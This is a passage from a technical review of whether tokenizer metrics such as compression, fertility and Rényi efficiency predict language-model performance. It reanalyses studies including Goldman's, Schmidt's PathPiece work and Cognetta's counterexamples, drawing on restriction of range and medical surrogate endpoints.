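| GPT-4 | 100,000 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 36.5 | 39.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 50,000 | 11.3 | 8.7 | 37.3 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 | 50,000 | 14.5 | 9.6 | 37.0 | 43.0 |

They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Six tokenizers make 15 pairs. For translation, only Falcon and GPT-4 changed places, so τ is (14 − 1) ÷ 15 = 0.87. It was 0.33 for multiple-choice questions. For summaries it was −0.07, which is no better than guessing.

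The choice of tokenizer made a big difference to translation. The small model with Aya 23's multilingual tokenizer did as well as the large model with GPT-NeoX's and better than the large model with GPT-2's. Aya 23's vocabulary gave its model more parameters, but the extra parameters can't fully explain the result, because Phi-3-mini's tokenizer came second with the smallest vocabulary.

In English, the tokenizers mostly gave similar results, so there was little difference for the small models to predict. The exception was GPT-4's tokenizer. The large model trained with it scored at least three points below the other large models on summarization, and the small model's results did not predict this. Lotz and colleagues trained each model only once, so we can't tell whether the large model's low score reflects a real weakness in the tokenizer or chance variation in training.

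#### Metrics based on Zipf's law

Lotz and colleagues used the same models to test new metrics. They reasoned that a tokenizer may suit a language if its token frequencies follow Zipf's law. They measured the slope of the fitted Zipf line, the average distance of the points from that line, the area under the frequency curve, and the number of distinct tokens the tokenizer used. The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with the performance of the large models.

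| Metric | Multiple choice | Summaries | Translation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token count | −0.59 | −0.09 | 0.77 |
| Distinct tokens | 0.29 | −0.09 | −0.79 |
| Area under the curve | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.77 |
| Distance from the line | 0.0 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Slope | 0.0 | −0.43 | −0.44 |

Models whose tokenizers produced fewer tokens tended to do better on multiple-choice questions and translation. The best new metrics predicted translation performance only marginally better than token count did, and none predicted the quality of English summaries.

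The researchers then used the metrics to predict which of two tokenizers would lead to better translations, leaving one tokenizer out of the fitting each time. They used F1 to score how well the predictions identified the comparisons that the left-out tokenizer won. Distance from the line averaged 0.70 and token count averaged 0.53. A combination of distance, slope and distinct tokens did best, at 0.76.

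The combination's advantage depends on a single comparison. GPT-2's tokenizer won only one of its 20 comparisons, against GPT-NeoX's in Czech. The combination predicted that win, and any method that missed it got an F1 of zero for GPT-2. Averaged over the other five tokenizers, distance from the line alone scores 0.84 and the combination scores 0.77.

They also predicted the full ranking in each language from results in the other three, with a τ of 0.73 for Czech and Chinese and 0.87 for German and Russian. But the six tokenizers rank similarly in every language, so copying the German ranking does just as well on average, with a τ of 0.87 for Czech and 0.73 for Russian and Chinese. This test therefore doesn't show that the metrics would work for a new tokenizer.

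#### Whether rankings hold as models grow

Meister later reported a larger test with 18 tokenizers and four model sizes. The table shows how well the bits-per-byte ranking at each smaller size matched the ranking at 1.27 billion parameters.

| Size of smaller model | Kendall's τ with the 1.27-billion-parameter ranking |
|---|---|
| 222 million | 0.765 |
| 381 million | 0.725 |
| 596 million | 0.752 |

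A τ of 0.75 means that about one pair in eight changed order. The 596-million-parameter models predicted the final ranking no better than the 222-million-parameter ones, so a developer could have used the smallest and saved compute. Some pairs would also change order if Meister retrained the largest models, because many of those models have close scores.

Some of the changes are larger. At 596 million parameters, a SuperBPE tokenizer, whose tokens can span several words, was 0.008 bits per byte better than a BPE tokenizer that always separates punctuation, but at 1.27 billion it was 0.005 worse. SuperBPE compresses more, so this reversal is consistent with Limisiewicz and colleagues' finding that the best level of compression falls as training compute grows. If that pattern is general, comparisons between small models will tend to overestimate how well tokenizers that compress heavily perform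 in larger ones, and training more small models won't correct the error.

TokSuite includes models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose average drops were 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the tokenizer than on model size. But all three models use Llama 3.2's tokenizer, so comparing them can't show whether tokenizers would rank the same at each size.

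A small trial model should also train on the same kind of text as the final one. Meister ranked 24 tokenizers by how well models using them predicted code, once for models trained on a general mixture and once for models trained only on mathematics and code. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.36, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.76. A developer building a coding model might therefore learn little from trial models trained mostly on web pages, even if they were as large as the final model.

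## Reading the correlations that made compression a standard proxy

Two studies, from 2019 and 2024, did much to establish compression as a proxy for tokenizer quality. Meister and colleagues still cite both as evidence for it, and Meister calls compression measures the most widely used intrinsic metrics. But both studies included tokenizers that no developer would seriously consider, so their correlations are less useful than they seem for choosing between two good tokenizers.

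### Translation with equal vocabularies

Gallé (2019), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of BPE*, proposed that BPE works well in machine translation because it compresses well. If so, then of two vocabularies of the same size, the one that covers a text with fewer tokens should give better translations. Gallé compared BPE with four other ways of choosing tokens:

| Method | How it chooses tokens |
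|---|---|
| BPE | Merges the most frequent adjacent pair |
| IRRMGP | Adds the string with the highest length × number of occurrences, and regularly drops tokens it no longer needs |
| MAXLEN | Adds the longest string that occurs more than once |
| SEQUITUR | Builds a grammar of repeated strings in one pass, from which Gallé kept the most used |
| RANDOM | Picks repeated strings at random |

Gallé trained two kinds of network on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs from talks and 330,000 Japanese–English pairs from Wikipedia. The vocabularies had 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, and each setting was run five times. Gallé measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one and penalizes translations that are too short.

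Methods that needed fewer tokens got higher BLEU scores. Gallé calls the correlation strong but shows it only in plots, without a coefficient. BPE compressed slightly worse than IRRMGP, but translation quality was about the same.

In two of Gallé's side experiments, shorter sequences came with worse translations. Cutting each word into the fewest tokens the vocabulary allowed produced worse translations than ordinary BPE, perhaps because a small change in a word could change all of its cuts. Letting tokens cross word boundaries also shortened the sequences and lowered BLEU, although Gallé had tuned the training settings for BPE within words. So even in this study, shorter sequences helped only when the tokenizer cut words consistently and kept tokens inside them.

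### A weaker result for length

Zouhar and colleagues also studied translation, using a million German–English sentence pairs, but found only a weak correlation for sequence length. They built BPE vocabularies of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens and deliberately made some of them worse by choosing merges partly at random. At the extreme, they always merged the least frequent pair, which in practice leaves text in single characters.

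| Metric | Pearson correlation with BLEU | Spearman correlation with BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length | −0.32 | −0.24 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Shannon efficiency | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Rényi efficiency, order 2.5 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The mixture of vocabulary sizes may explain why length predicted performance so much worse than in Gallé's study. Gowda and May (2020), in *Finding the Optimal Vocabulary Size for Neural Machine Translation*, found that BLEU rises and then falls as a BPE vocabulary grows, even though sequences keep getting shorter. With up to 1.3 million training pairs, a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens was a good compromise, which is in the middle of Zouhar and colleagues' range. Shorter sequences therefore go with better translations below the peak but worse ones above it, and the two trends partly cancel. Gallé avoided this by comparing only vocabularies of equal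 size.

The 0.78 for Rényi efficiency should be read with some caution because Zouhar and colleagues chose the order that best fitted half of their data. Their p-values imply that the correlations in the table come from about 25 tokenizers, presumably the other half, so the result isn't simply an artifact of fitting. But both halves share a language pair and a method of spoiling BPE. With 25 tokenizers, the 95 percent confidence intervals are also wide, roughly 0.56 to 0.90 for Rényi efficiency and −0.64 to 0.09 for length, so length could be anything from nearly useless to fairly good as a predictor here.

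A smaller replication used two other translation directions and three more quality scores. Two of these, BLEURT and COMET, are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and the third, chrF, compares short character sequences. The table gives the percentage of the variation in each score that each metric explains.

| Score | English to German: length | English to German: Rényi | Czech to English: length | Czech to English: Rényi |
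|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0 | 53 | 4 | 32 |
| chrF | 4 | 33 | 24 | 35 |
| BLEURT | 23 | 12 | 51 | 17 |
| COMET | 13 | 19 | 17 | 39 |

Rényi efficiency has the stronger correlation in six of the eight comparisons, but length has the stronger correlation in both comparisons that use BLEURT. BLEU is itself a proxy for human judgment, so part of Rényi efficiency's large lead may reflect how BLEU scores translations.

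### Six tokenizers built from less and less text

Goldman and colleagues varied compression by changing how much text they used to build a BPE tokenizer, from a million documents down to none. The tokenizer built from a million documents splits "compressing" into "compress ing", the one built from a single document splits it into "comp re ss ing", and the one built from no documents splits it into single characters.

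For each tokenizer, they trained English models with 10 million, 128 million and 1 billion parameters, not counting the token vectors. They then trained the models further on two classification tasks and two generation tasks. The classification tasks were deciding whether two questions are duplicates (QQP) and whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI). The generation tasks were summarizing a news article in one sentence (XSum) and writing a question from a paragraph and an answer (QG-QA). The table shows the billion-parameter models.

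| Documents | Tokens (millions) | Extra tokens | QQP | MultiNLI | XSum | QG-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 9.34 | – | 88.02 | 88.24 | 47.71 | 33.09 |
| 1,000 | 9.54 | 2% | 87.38 | 88.32 | 47.53 | 32.95 |
| 100 | 10.49 | 12% | 88.30 | 88.75 | 47.69 | 32.99 |
| 10 | 15.13 | 62% | 87.44 | 88.27 | 47.07 | 30.51 |
| 1 | 20.65 | 121% | 86.07 | 86.67 | 46.33 | 28.42 |
| 0 | 39.48 | 323% | 83.13 | 84.59 | 44.69 | 24.91 |

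The Pearson correlations between token count and score range from −0.97 to −0.99. Goldman and colleagues conclude that compression is a reliable indicator of tokenization quality.

The tokenizers also differed in vocabulary size, and the models trained on different amounts of text. A small sample of text doesn't contain enough distinct strings to fill a vocabulary of 32,000, so the vocabularies shrank to 23,000 entries for a hundred documents, 3,700 for ten and 1,000 for one. All the models trained for the same number of steps on examples of at most 1,024 tokens, so the character-level model got through less than a quarter as much text as the model with the best tokenizer. Goldman and colleagues count the extra text as a real benefit of compression, but the low scores at the bottom of the table may be due as much to the smaller amount of training text as to how the tokenizer split it.

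### How the poorest tokenizers make the correlation

The three best compressors are within 12 percent of each other, and their models' scores barely differ. On both classification tasks, the model whose tokenizer produces the most tokens of the three scores highest. The next table gives the Pearson correlations recalculated from Goldman and colleagues' results as the poorest tokenizers are removed one at a time.

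| Tokenizers included | QQP | MultiNLI | XSum | QG-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | −0.98 | −0.97 | −0.99 | −0.98 |
| Best five | −0.87 | −0.87 | −0.98 | −1.00 |
| Best four | −0.41 | −0.17 | −0.93 | −0.99 |
| Best three | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.40 |

For classification, most of the correlation disappears without the two poorest tokenizers. For generation it survives until only the best three remain.

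The last row doesn't show that compression stops mattering, or that it does harm on MultiNLI. Three tokenizers would come out in exactly the reverse of the expected order one time in six by chance, and this could have happened on any of four tasks. The expected differences are also tiny. A straight line fitted to all six MultiNLI scores predicts a fall of 0.15 points from the best compressor to the third best. The actual score rose by 0.51 points, but the reported error margins cover only repeated fine-tuning, so we don't know how much the scores would vary across repeated pretraining runs.

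A correlation can shrink like this even when the underlying relationship stays the same. Suppose every extra million tokens costs a model b points, the token counts have a standard deviation of s million, and everything else that affects the score has a standard deviation of n points. Then

correlation = −b × s ÷ √((b × s)² + n²)

Let b be 0.15 and n be 0.3. If s is 12, about the spread of Goldman and colleagues' six tokenizers, the correlation is −0.99. If s is 0.6, about the spread of the best three, it is −0.29. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range. Bland and Altman, quoted in *A ratiometric-based measure of gene co-expression*, point out that a correlation coefficient depends on the population as well as the variables. So a correlation of −0.99 describes the particular tokenizers in a study, and a developer choosing between two ordinary BPE tokenizers is working with a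 much narrower range.

Researchers found the same problem with translation metrics. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) reexamined how well automatic scores agreed with human ratings in a 2019 translation competition. For 22 English-to-German systems, scores from the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings. When they removed two systems that were much worse than the rest, the correlation fell to −0.01. YiSi-2 could therefore be used to identify a very bad system, but not to rank the other 20. BLEU's correlation fell less, from 0.97 to 0.81.

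Mathur and colleagues treat a system as an outlier if its human rating is much farther from the median than is typical. Applying this rule to the MultiNLI scores removes the character-level and one-document tokenizers, and the remaining tokenizers have the correlation of −0.17 shown in the third row. Mathur and colleagues also show that correlations are unstable in small groups. Among German-to-English systems, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation for the top four was −1.

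### What counts as significant with six tokenizers

Goldman and colleagues also report Spearman correlations and note that with six tokenizers, a correlation must reach 0.829 to be significant. Six tokenizers can be ranked in 720 orders. If compression had no effect, all of these would be equally likely, and 21 of them (2.9 percent) give a correlation of at least 0.829. The next lower possible value is 0.771, and 37 orders (5.1 percent) give at least that, just over the usual 5 percent limit.

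The University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs* confirms that this threshold is for a one-sided test, which counts only correlations in the expected direction. A one-sided test is defensible here because Goldman and colleagues predicted the direction. A two-sided test requires 0.886, according to a University of Washington table. Ten of Goldman and colleagues' twelve correlations pass the one-sided threshold, and nine pass the two-sided one. The two that fail both are for classification with the billion-parameter model, on QQP (0.71) and MultiNLI (0.60). Lotz and colleagues also compared six tokenizers, so their correlation of −0.59 between token count and multiple-choice scores is far from significant too.

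Passing the threshold only makes it unlikely that compression and performance are unrelated across all six tokenizers. If the three poor tokenizers rank correctly at the bottom but the three good ones are in reverse order, the correlation is still 0.77. If only two neighboring good tokenizers are swapped, it is 0.94, which passes easily.

### Generation tasks and small models

The effect of a poor tokenizer depended on the task and the model. The table shows how much lower the English models scored with single-character tokens than with the best tokenizer, as a percentage of the best tokenizer's score.

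| Model size | QQP | MultiNLI | XSum | QG-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.6 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 24.7 |
| 128 million | 7.1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21.2 |
| 10 million | 10.7 | 3.6 | 31.9 | 24.6 |

Goldman and colleagues argue that generation depends more on the tokenizer than classification does, because the model uses it at every step of its answer. In classification, the model reads the text and then outputs one of a few fixed labels. Rare words probably matter as well. Except for the character-level one, the tokenizers treat very common words almost identically, and they differ mainly on rare words. In a large English sample, 162 common words made up 47 percent of the text. The models' scores on generation tasks also differed most when the expected answer contained rarer words.

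They suggest that a poor tokenizer hurts larger models less because those models have spare capacity to compensate. The evidence is mixed. On XSum, the smallest model lost five times as large a share of its score as the largest did, but on question generation the two lost the same share, and on MultiNLI size made almost no difference.

The Turkish experiment used only three tokenizers, built from a million documents, ten documents and none, the last of which split text into single characters. That was too few for Goldman and colleagues to calculate correlations. In the billion-parameter model, the ten-document tokenizer scored within 0.8 points of the best one on all three tasks, while single characters scored 4 to 6 points lower. On summaries, using single characters reduced the billion-parameter model's score by 14 percent, compared with 4 percent for the 10-million-parameter model. The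 Turkish results therefore confirm that a very poor tokenizer usually lowers scores, but not that it always lowers them more in small models.

### Tokenizers that a developer might use

Ali, Fromm and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training*, compared tokenizers that a developer might realistically choose. They built 24 with BPE or UnigramLM, half for English and half for a mixture of English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, with vocabularies from 33,000 to 100,000 tokens. They trained a 2.6-billion-parameter model with each, plus two with GPT-2's tokenizer. The training took about 59,000 GPU hours in total.

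They tested fertility and parity. Parity compares the number of tokens a tokenizer needs for the same sentences in two languages, and a ratio near 1 means it treats them equally. Neither metric had a consistent correlation with performance across tasks and languages. In one group of tasks, low fertility mostly went with better scores, and in another the correlations looked random. (The text calls both groups "non-English", apparently by mistake, so it is unclear which was which.)

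Ali and colleagues hypothesize that fertility predicts performance only while there is still much room to lower it. For English, fertility was already close to its minimum at 33,000 tokens, so a larger vocabulary gained little. For the five-language mixture, it kept falling as the vocabulary grew. The average scores fit this loosely:

| Vocabulary | English models | Multilingual models |
|---|---|---|
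| 33,000 | 49.55 | 40.37 |
| 50,000 | 49.90 | 40.21 |
| 82,000 | 49.12 | 40.88 |
| 100,000 | 49.74 | 40.89 |

The English scores show no trend, while the multilingual ones rise by about half a point. Ali and colleagues trained each model only once, so a gap that small could be seed noise. Restriction of range also applies to this study, because tokenizers that all compress well can't give a strong correlation unless their models' scores are very precise. Lopardo and colleagues reported in 2026 that no metric predicts performance consistently, which could have a similar explanation where the tokenizers they compared were close in quality.

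GPT-2's tokenizer is the exception, because a developer could have used fertility to predict its poor multilingual performance. It was built mainly for English, and its model had the second-best average among the English models. On the multilingual mixture, it had the worst average, 39.4, compared with 41.4 for the best tokenizer. It split German words into more pieces than a multilingual BPE tokenizer with a vocabulary of about the same size, so it needed about 55 percent more compute per German word.

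Ali and colleagues conclude that low fertility may be necessary for good performance but is not sufficient. This fits the evidence better than either accepting or dismissing compression as a proxy. Dismissing compression because it ranks good tokenizers badly would repeat an old mistake about entrance exams. An exam may predict poorly which admitted students will do best and still be good at screening out applicants who would fail. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* traces the warning against this mistake to the psychologist Cyril Burt.

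A developer can therefore use compression to reject a tokenizer that produces 60 percent more tokens than another with a similar vocabulary size, especially if the model has to generate text. Goldman and colleagues' results give no reason to prefer the better compressor for quality when the difference is 12 percent, and they tested no differences between 12 and 62 percent. In Yavuz and colleagues' study, the UnigramLM tokenizer produced 15 percent more tokens than BPE. That difference is in the untested range, so a developer can't use these correlations to choose between the two.

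## Changing the metric on purpose to see whether performance follows

A developer who designs a tokenizer to score well on a metric assumes that raising the score will improve the model. Even a nearly perfect correlation between the score and performance among existing tokenizers doesn't guarantee this.

Suppose a teacher estimates the size of pupils' vocabularies by testing them on 50 words from a dictionary. This works because pupils who know more of the 50 usually know more of the other words too. But if the pupils get the list in advance and memorize it, they will all score 50, and the teacher will learn nothing about their vocabularies. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general rule that a good measure of a goal tends to stop tracking it once people aim at the measure itself.

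To see how this could happen with tokenizers, suppose a tokenizer's score is q + e, where q improves the model and e has no effect on it. If q has a standard deviation of 3 among existing tokenizers and e has an independent standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the score and q is 3 ÷ √(3² + 1²) ≈ 0.95. A designer who finds a way to add 10 to e will get by far the best score without improving the model.

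### How medicine tests its proxies

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. A drug's effect on survival can take years to observe, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumor size. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined a surrogate as valid if testing whether a treatment changes the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. According to Weir and Taylor (2022) in *Informed decision‐making*, the key criterion is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Patients with the same surrogate value should have the same risk whether or not they took the drug.

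Here are two invented drugs for high blood pressure, where the true outcome is having a stroke.

| Patients | Blood pressure controlled | Strokes if controlled | Strokes if not controlled | Strokes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 40% | 5% | 15% | 11% |
| Drug A | 80% | 5% | 15% | 7% |
| Drug B | 80% | 12% | 22% | 14% |

Blood pressure meets Prentice's criterion for drug A, which prevents strokes only by controlling blood pressure, but not for drug B, which has a separate harmful effect. Drug B controls blood pressure just as well, and patients with controlled blood pressure have fewer strokes in every row, but the drug causes more strokes than it prevents. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, call this the surrogate paradox and note that it can also arise when a hidden factor affects both the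 surrogate and the outcome, or when the treatment improves the surrogate in some patients and the outcome in others.

A real case involved the heart drugs encainide and flecainide, which suppress extra heartbeats. After a heart attack, these extra beats are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death. A trial took patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to stay on a drug or switch to a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). Flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart, which can cause dangerous rhythms where the muscle is short of blood (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*).

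*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes whether patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes from whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Testing the second requires data from several trials. The paper describes an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients who received drugs before surgery. Patients whose tumors had disappeared by surgery had less than half the risk of later relapse or death, but a treatment's effect on tumor disappearance explained only 3 percent of the variation in its effect on this risk. Patients with milder disease may do well on both measures whatever the treatment, which would create a correlation between patients but not between treatments.

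A correlation across existing tokenizers is observational evidence. To test the relationship experimentally, researchers can change a tokenizer's design, measure how much the metric changes, and train models to see whether performance changes with it.

### Cutting text into the fewest tokens

Schmidt and colleagues ran this kind of trial for compression. They built PathPiece, a tokenizer that splits any text into the fewest tokens a given vocabulary allows. It treats the positions between characters as points and each token as a link of length 1 between two points, then finds the shortest path from the start of the text to the end.

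Suppose the vocabulary contains all single letters and the tokens "un", "us", "ed", "use", "unu" and "sed". PathPiece goes through the word "unused" from left to right and records the fewest tokens that can cover the word up to each letter.

| Text so far | Fewest tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | u |
| un | 1 | un |
| unu | 1 | unu |
| unus | 2 | us |
| unuse | 2 | use |
| unused | 2 | sed |

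For the last row, the final token could be "d", "ed" or "sed". These leave "unuse", "unus" and "unu", which take 2, 2 and 1 tokens, so the totals are 3, 3 and 2. PathPiece picks "sed", goes back to the row for "unu" and gets "unu sed". A BPE tokenizer that had learned "ed", "us" and "un" before the other merges would produce "un us ed". PathPiece uses one fewer token but doesn't keep the prefix "un" and the ending "ed" as separate tokens.

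Schmidt and colleagues trained 64 English models on about 200 billion tokens each. Of these, 54 had 350 million parameters and covered 18 tokenizer designs at three vocabulary sizes, from about 33,000 to 49,000 entries. The other ten had 1.3 or 2.4 billion parameters. They tested the models on ten multiple-choice tasks covering science, common sense and reading, chosen because a small BPE model scored well above chance on them. Guessing would average 32 percent across the ten tasks.

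Their cleanest comparison keeps the vocabulary the same and changes only the segmentation. The table shows results for the 350-million-parameter models, averaged over the three vocabulary sizes. The token counts come from a fixed body of text.

| Vocabulary | Segmentation | Tokens (billions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | BPE's merges | 1.49 | 49.0 |
| BPE | Longest token first | 1.48 | 49.0 |
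| BPE | Fewest tokens | 1.47 | 46.5 |
| UnigramLM | Most probable | 1.77 | 49.0 |
| UnigramLM | Longest token first | 1.79 | 48.3 |
| UnigramLM | Fewest tokens | 1.75 | 43.6 |

Splitting text into the fewest tokens lowered accuracy by 2.5 points with BPE's vocabulary and by 5.4 points with UnigramLM's. The 5.4-point drop is about a third of the UnigramLM models' original margin over guessing. Accuracy fell even though the models that used the fewest tokens had a slight advantage. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so these models saw more text.

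Schmidt and colleagues checked whether the losses could be due to chance by running the Wilcoxon signed-rank test on 30 pairs of scores, one for each task at each vocabulary size. The test ranks the differences by size and checks whether the larger ones mostly favor one side. Both losses had p-values below 0.0001. These values are probably too low, because the 30 pairs come from only three pairs of models, but the loss appeared at all three vocabulary sizes.

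However, the token count fell by only about 1 percent, because the usual segmentations were close to the minimum. The shorter sequences are very unlikely to have caused such large losses. The more likely cause is where the words are split, as in "unu sed". Gallé had already found that segmenting text into the fewest tokens made translations worse. These results disprove the claim that fewer tokens always help, but they are weak evidence of what a large change in the token count would do.

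### Larger changes in the token count

Other comparisons in the same study changed the token count more. PathPiece can also build a vocabulary by starting from 262,144 candidate tokens and repeatedly dropping those whose removal adds the fewest tokens to the text. The candidates can come from BPE, UnigramLM or a list of frequent strings. Each change in the next table reduces the token count.

| Change | Tokens (billions) | Accuracy (%) |
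|---|---|---|
| Use BPE instead of UnigramLM | 1.77 → 1.49 | 49.0 → 49.0 |
| Start PathPiece from BPE's tokens, not UnigramLM's | 1.73 → 1.46 | 48.0 → 49.4 |
| Start PathPiece from frequent strings, not BPE's tokens | 1.46 → 1.33 | 49.4 → 44.7 |
| Let PathPiece attach a space to the next word | 2.31 → 1.44 | 46.7 → 45.5 |
| Let PathPiece's tokens cross word boundaries | 1.44 → 1.27 | 45.5 → 43.2 |

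Accuracy rose after one of these changes, stayed level after another and fell after three. The last change produced tokens such as "ation is" and " to b", which join a whole word to a fragment of its neighbor. Each change affects more than the token count, so none isolates the effect of compression. But a developer who wants more compression has to choose a method, and the method seems to matter more than the number of tokens saved.

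In the first row, UnigramLM produced 19 percent more tokens than BPE, and its models did equally well on these English tasks. This result also helps fill the gap in Goldman and colleagues' evidence between 12 and 62 percent extra tokens.

Token count clearly fails Prentice's criterion. If it captured everything about a tokenizer that affects accuracy, tokenizers with nearly equal counts would give equally good models. But six of the 18 designs produced between 1.44 and 1.49 billion tokens, and their accuracies ranged from 44.8 to 49.4 percent, almost as wide a range as across all 18.

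PathPiece, when started from BPE's tokens, was the best of the six and also ranked first overall. Its segmentation, which uses the fewest possible tokens, did badly with ordinary BPE and UnigramLM vocabularies but can work well with a vocabulary built for it. However, PathPiece's lead over the next four designs was not statistically significant, and the lead disappeared in larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, PathPiece scored 49.2 percent, while BPE scored 53.1, and at 2.4 billion it came last of the four designs tested. The 1.3-billion-parameter result may be partly noise, since that model's accuracy dropped unexpectedly at the end of training.

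Across all 54 small models, the Pearson correlation between token count and accuracy was 0.241, so more tokens went with slightly higher accuracy. Even if the models were independent, the correlation would need to reach about 0.27 to be significant, and they share only 18 designs. The study is therefore best read as finding no clear relationship. Rényi efficiency predicted accuracy no better, with a correlation of −0.151 at order 2.5.

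#### Choosing BPE's merges at random

Sälevä and Lignos (2023), in *What changes when you randomly choose BPE merge operations?*, changed compression much more, and in the opposite direction. In one version of their experiment, they chose each BPE merge uniformly at random from all the pairs in the text instead of taking the most frequent pair. This made sequences about three times as long. They trained models to translate from English into four languages and ran each setting ten times. The table gives BLEU scores.

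| Target language | Standard, 2,000 merges | Random, 2,000 merges | Standard, 32,000 merges | Random, 32,000 merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 18.1 | 17.5 | 16.1 | 16.9 |
| Finnish | 16.4 | 15.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| German | 24.6 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 22.9 |
| Uzbek | 47.3 | 37.9 | 48.6 | 41.7 |

Standard BPE did better than random merges in seven of the eight comparisons, which is some support for compression. But the loss from tripling the sequence length ranged from 9.5 points in Uzbek to none in Estonian with 32,000 merges, where random merges did better. In Sälevä and Lignos's statistical model, the loss was clear only for German and Uzbek. Random merges probably also fill the vocabulary with rare, unhelpful tokens, so length may not explain the whole loss even in those two languages.

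They also tested two milder versions. One made a pair's chance of selection proportional to its frequency, which lowered performance by 0.2 to 0.7 points in Estonian, Finnish and German. The other used a softmax, which makes the chance proportional to e raised to the frequency, and it performed almost exactly like standard BPE. Under that formula, a pair that occurs 1,010 times is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be picked as one that occurs 1,000 times, so the choice is hardly random.

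### Raising Rényi efficiency while making translation worse

Raising Rényi efficiency without improving the tokenizer is even easier. The four tokens with frequencies 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125 have an efficiency of 0.77 at order 2. If the most common token gets an identical copy, and a coin flip decides which of the two to use each time, the frequencies become 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their squares add up to 0.21875, so the Rényi entropy is 2.19 bits. Dividing by log₂ 5 = 2.32 gives an efficiency of 0.94.

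The text and the cuts are the same as before. Ordinary entropy also rises, from 1.75 to 2.25 bits per token. The whole increase comes from the coin flip that half of the tokens now require, which adds 0.5 × 1 bit of randomness unrelated to the text.

Cognetta, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tried this on real translation models in *Two Counterexamples to Tokenization and the Noiseless Channel*. (Zouhar had also co-written the paper that proposed Rényi efficiency as a metric.) They trained models to translate German talks into English and made several copies of the most frequent tokens in each BPE vocabulary.

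The other construction picks some tokens at random and undoes the merges that created them. For example, BPE might split "encoding" into "encod ing". If "encod" and "cod" are among the chosen tokens, the split becomes "en co d ing". Removing a common token spreads its occurrences over its parts, which can make token use more even. The table shows results for vocabularies of 6,000 entries, with efficiency at order 3.

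| Tokenizer | Rényi efficiency | Tokens per line | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 0.444 | 24.1 | 33.9 |
| 3 copies of the 100 commonest tokens | 0.560 | 24.1 | 32.3 |
| 5 copies of the 100 commonest tokens | 0.612 | 24.1 | 31.6 |
| 3 copies of the 500 commonest tokens | 0.552 | 24.1 | 32.4 |
| 5 copies of the 500 commonest tokens | 0.598 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| 500 of the 2,000 commonest tokens undone | 0.468 | 29.5 | 33.5 |
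| 1,000 of the 2,000 commonest tokens undone | 0.441 | 37.6 | 32.9 |
| 500 of all tokens undone | 0.458 | 25.8 | 33.7 |
| 1,000 of all tokens undone | 0.473 | 27.9 | 33.6 |

Copying is the stronger counterexample. Cognetta and colleagues tested 16 settings across four vocabulary sizes, and efficiency rose in all of them. BLEU fell by between 1.0 and 3.4 points in 15 of them, and in the other the model never learned to translate, despite ten attempts. Copying doesn't change the token count, so a developer who also checked that count would not detect the problem.

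The evidence from undoing merges is weaker. The paper reports that efficiency rose in every case, but it fell slightly in one of the settings shown here. When the choice was from all the tokens instead of the 2,000 most common, most of the losses in BLEU were small, and one setting with a vocabulary of 9,000 did very slightly better than BPE. Undoing merges also makes sequences longer, so picking the tokenizer with the lower token count would have identified the better one in most cases.

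Copies may hurt translation partly because the program keeps only the few most probable partial translations at each step. If the model splits a probability of 0.5 for "the" among five copies, each gets 0.1, and a wrong word with a probability of 0.2 will rank above all of them.

Duplicate tokens also slow down learning. Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, duplicated all 16,000 tokens in a language model's vocabulary and chose between the two copies at random. They added the copies' probabilities together before scoring the model, so splitting probability between copies did not itself worsen the score. The model learned that the copies were related, since their vectors ended up pointing in similar directions, but perplexity still rose from 21.9 to 22.7. Training the original model on 15 percent less text raised perplexity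 by about as much, which means the model with duplicates needed about 17 percent more data to do equally well.

### Whether artificial tokenizers matter

Cognetta and colleagues say that their tokenizers lie outside the range people use. No developer would give a commercial model five copies of the word "the", for example. They also say that their results shouldn't discourage developers from using Rényi efficiency to compare two practical tokenizers.

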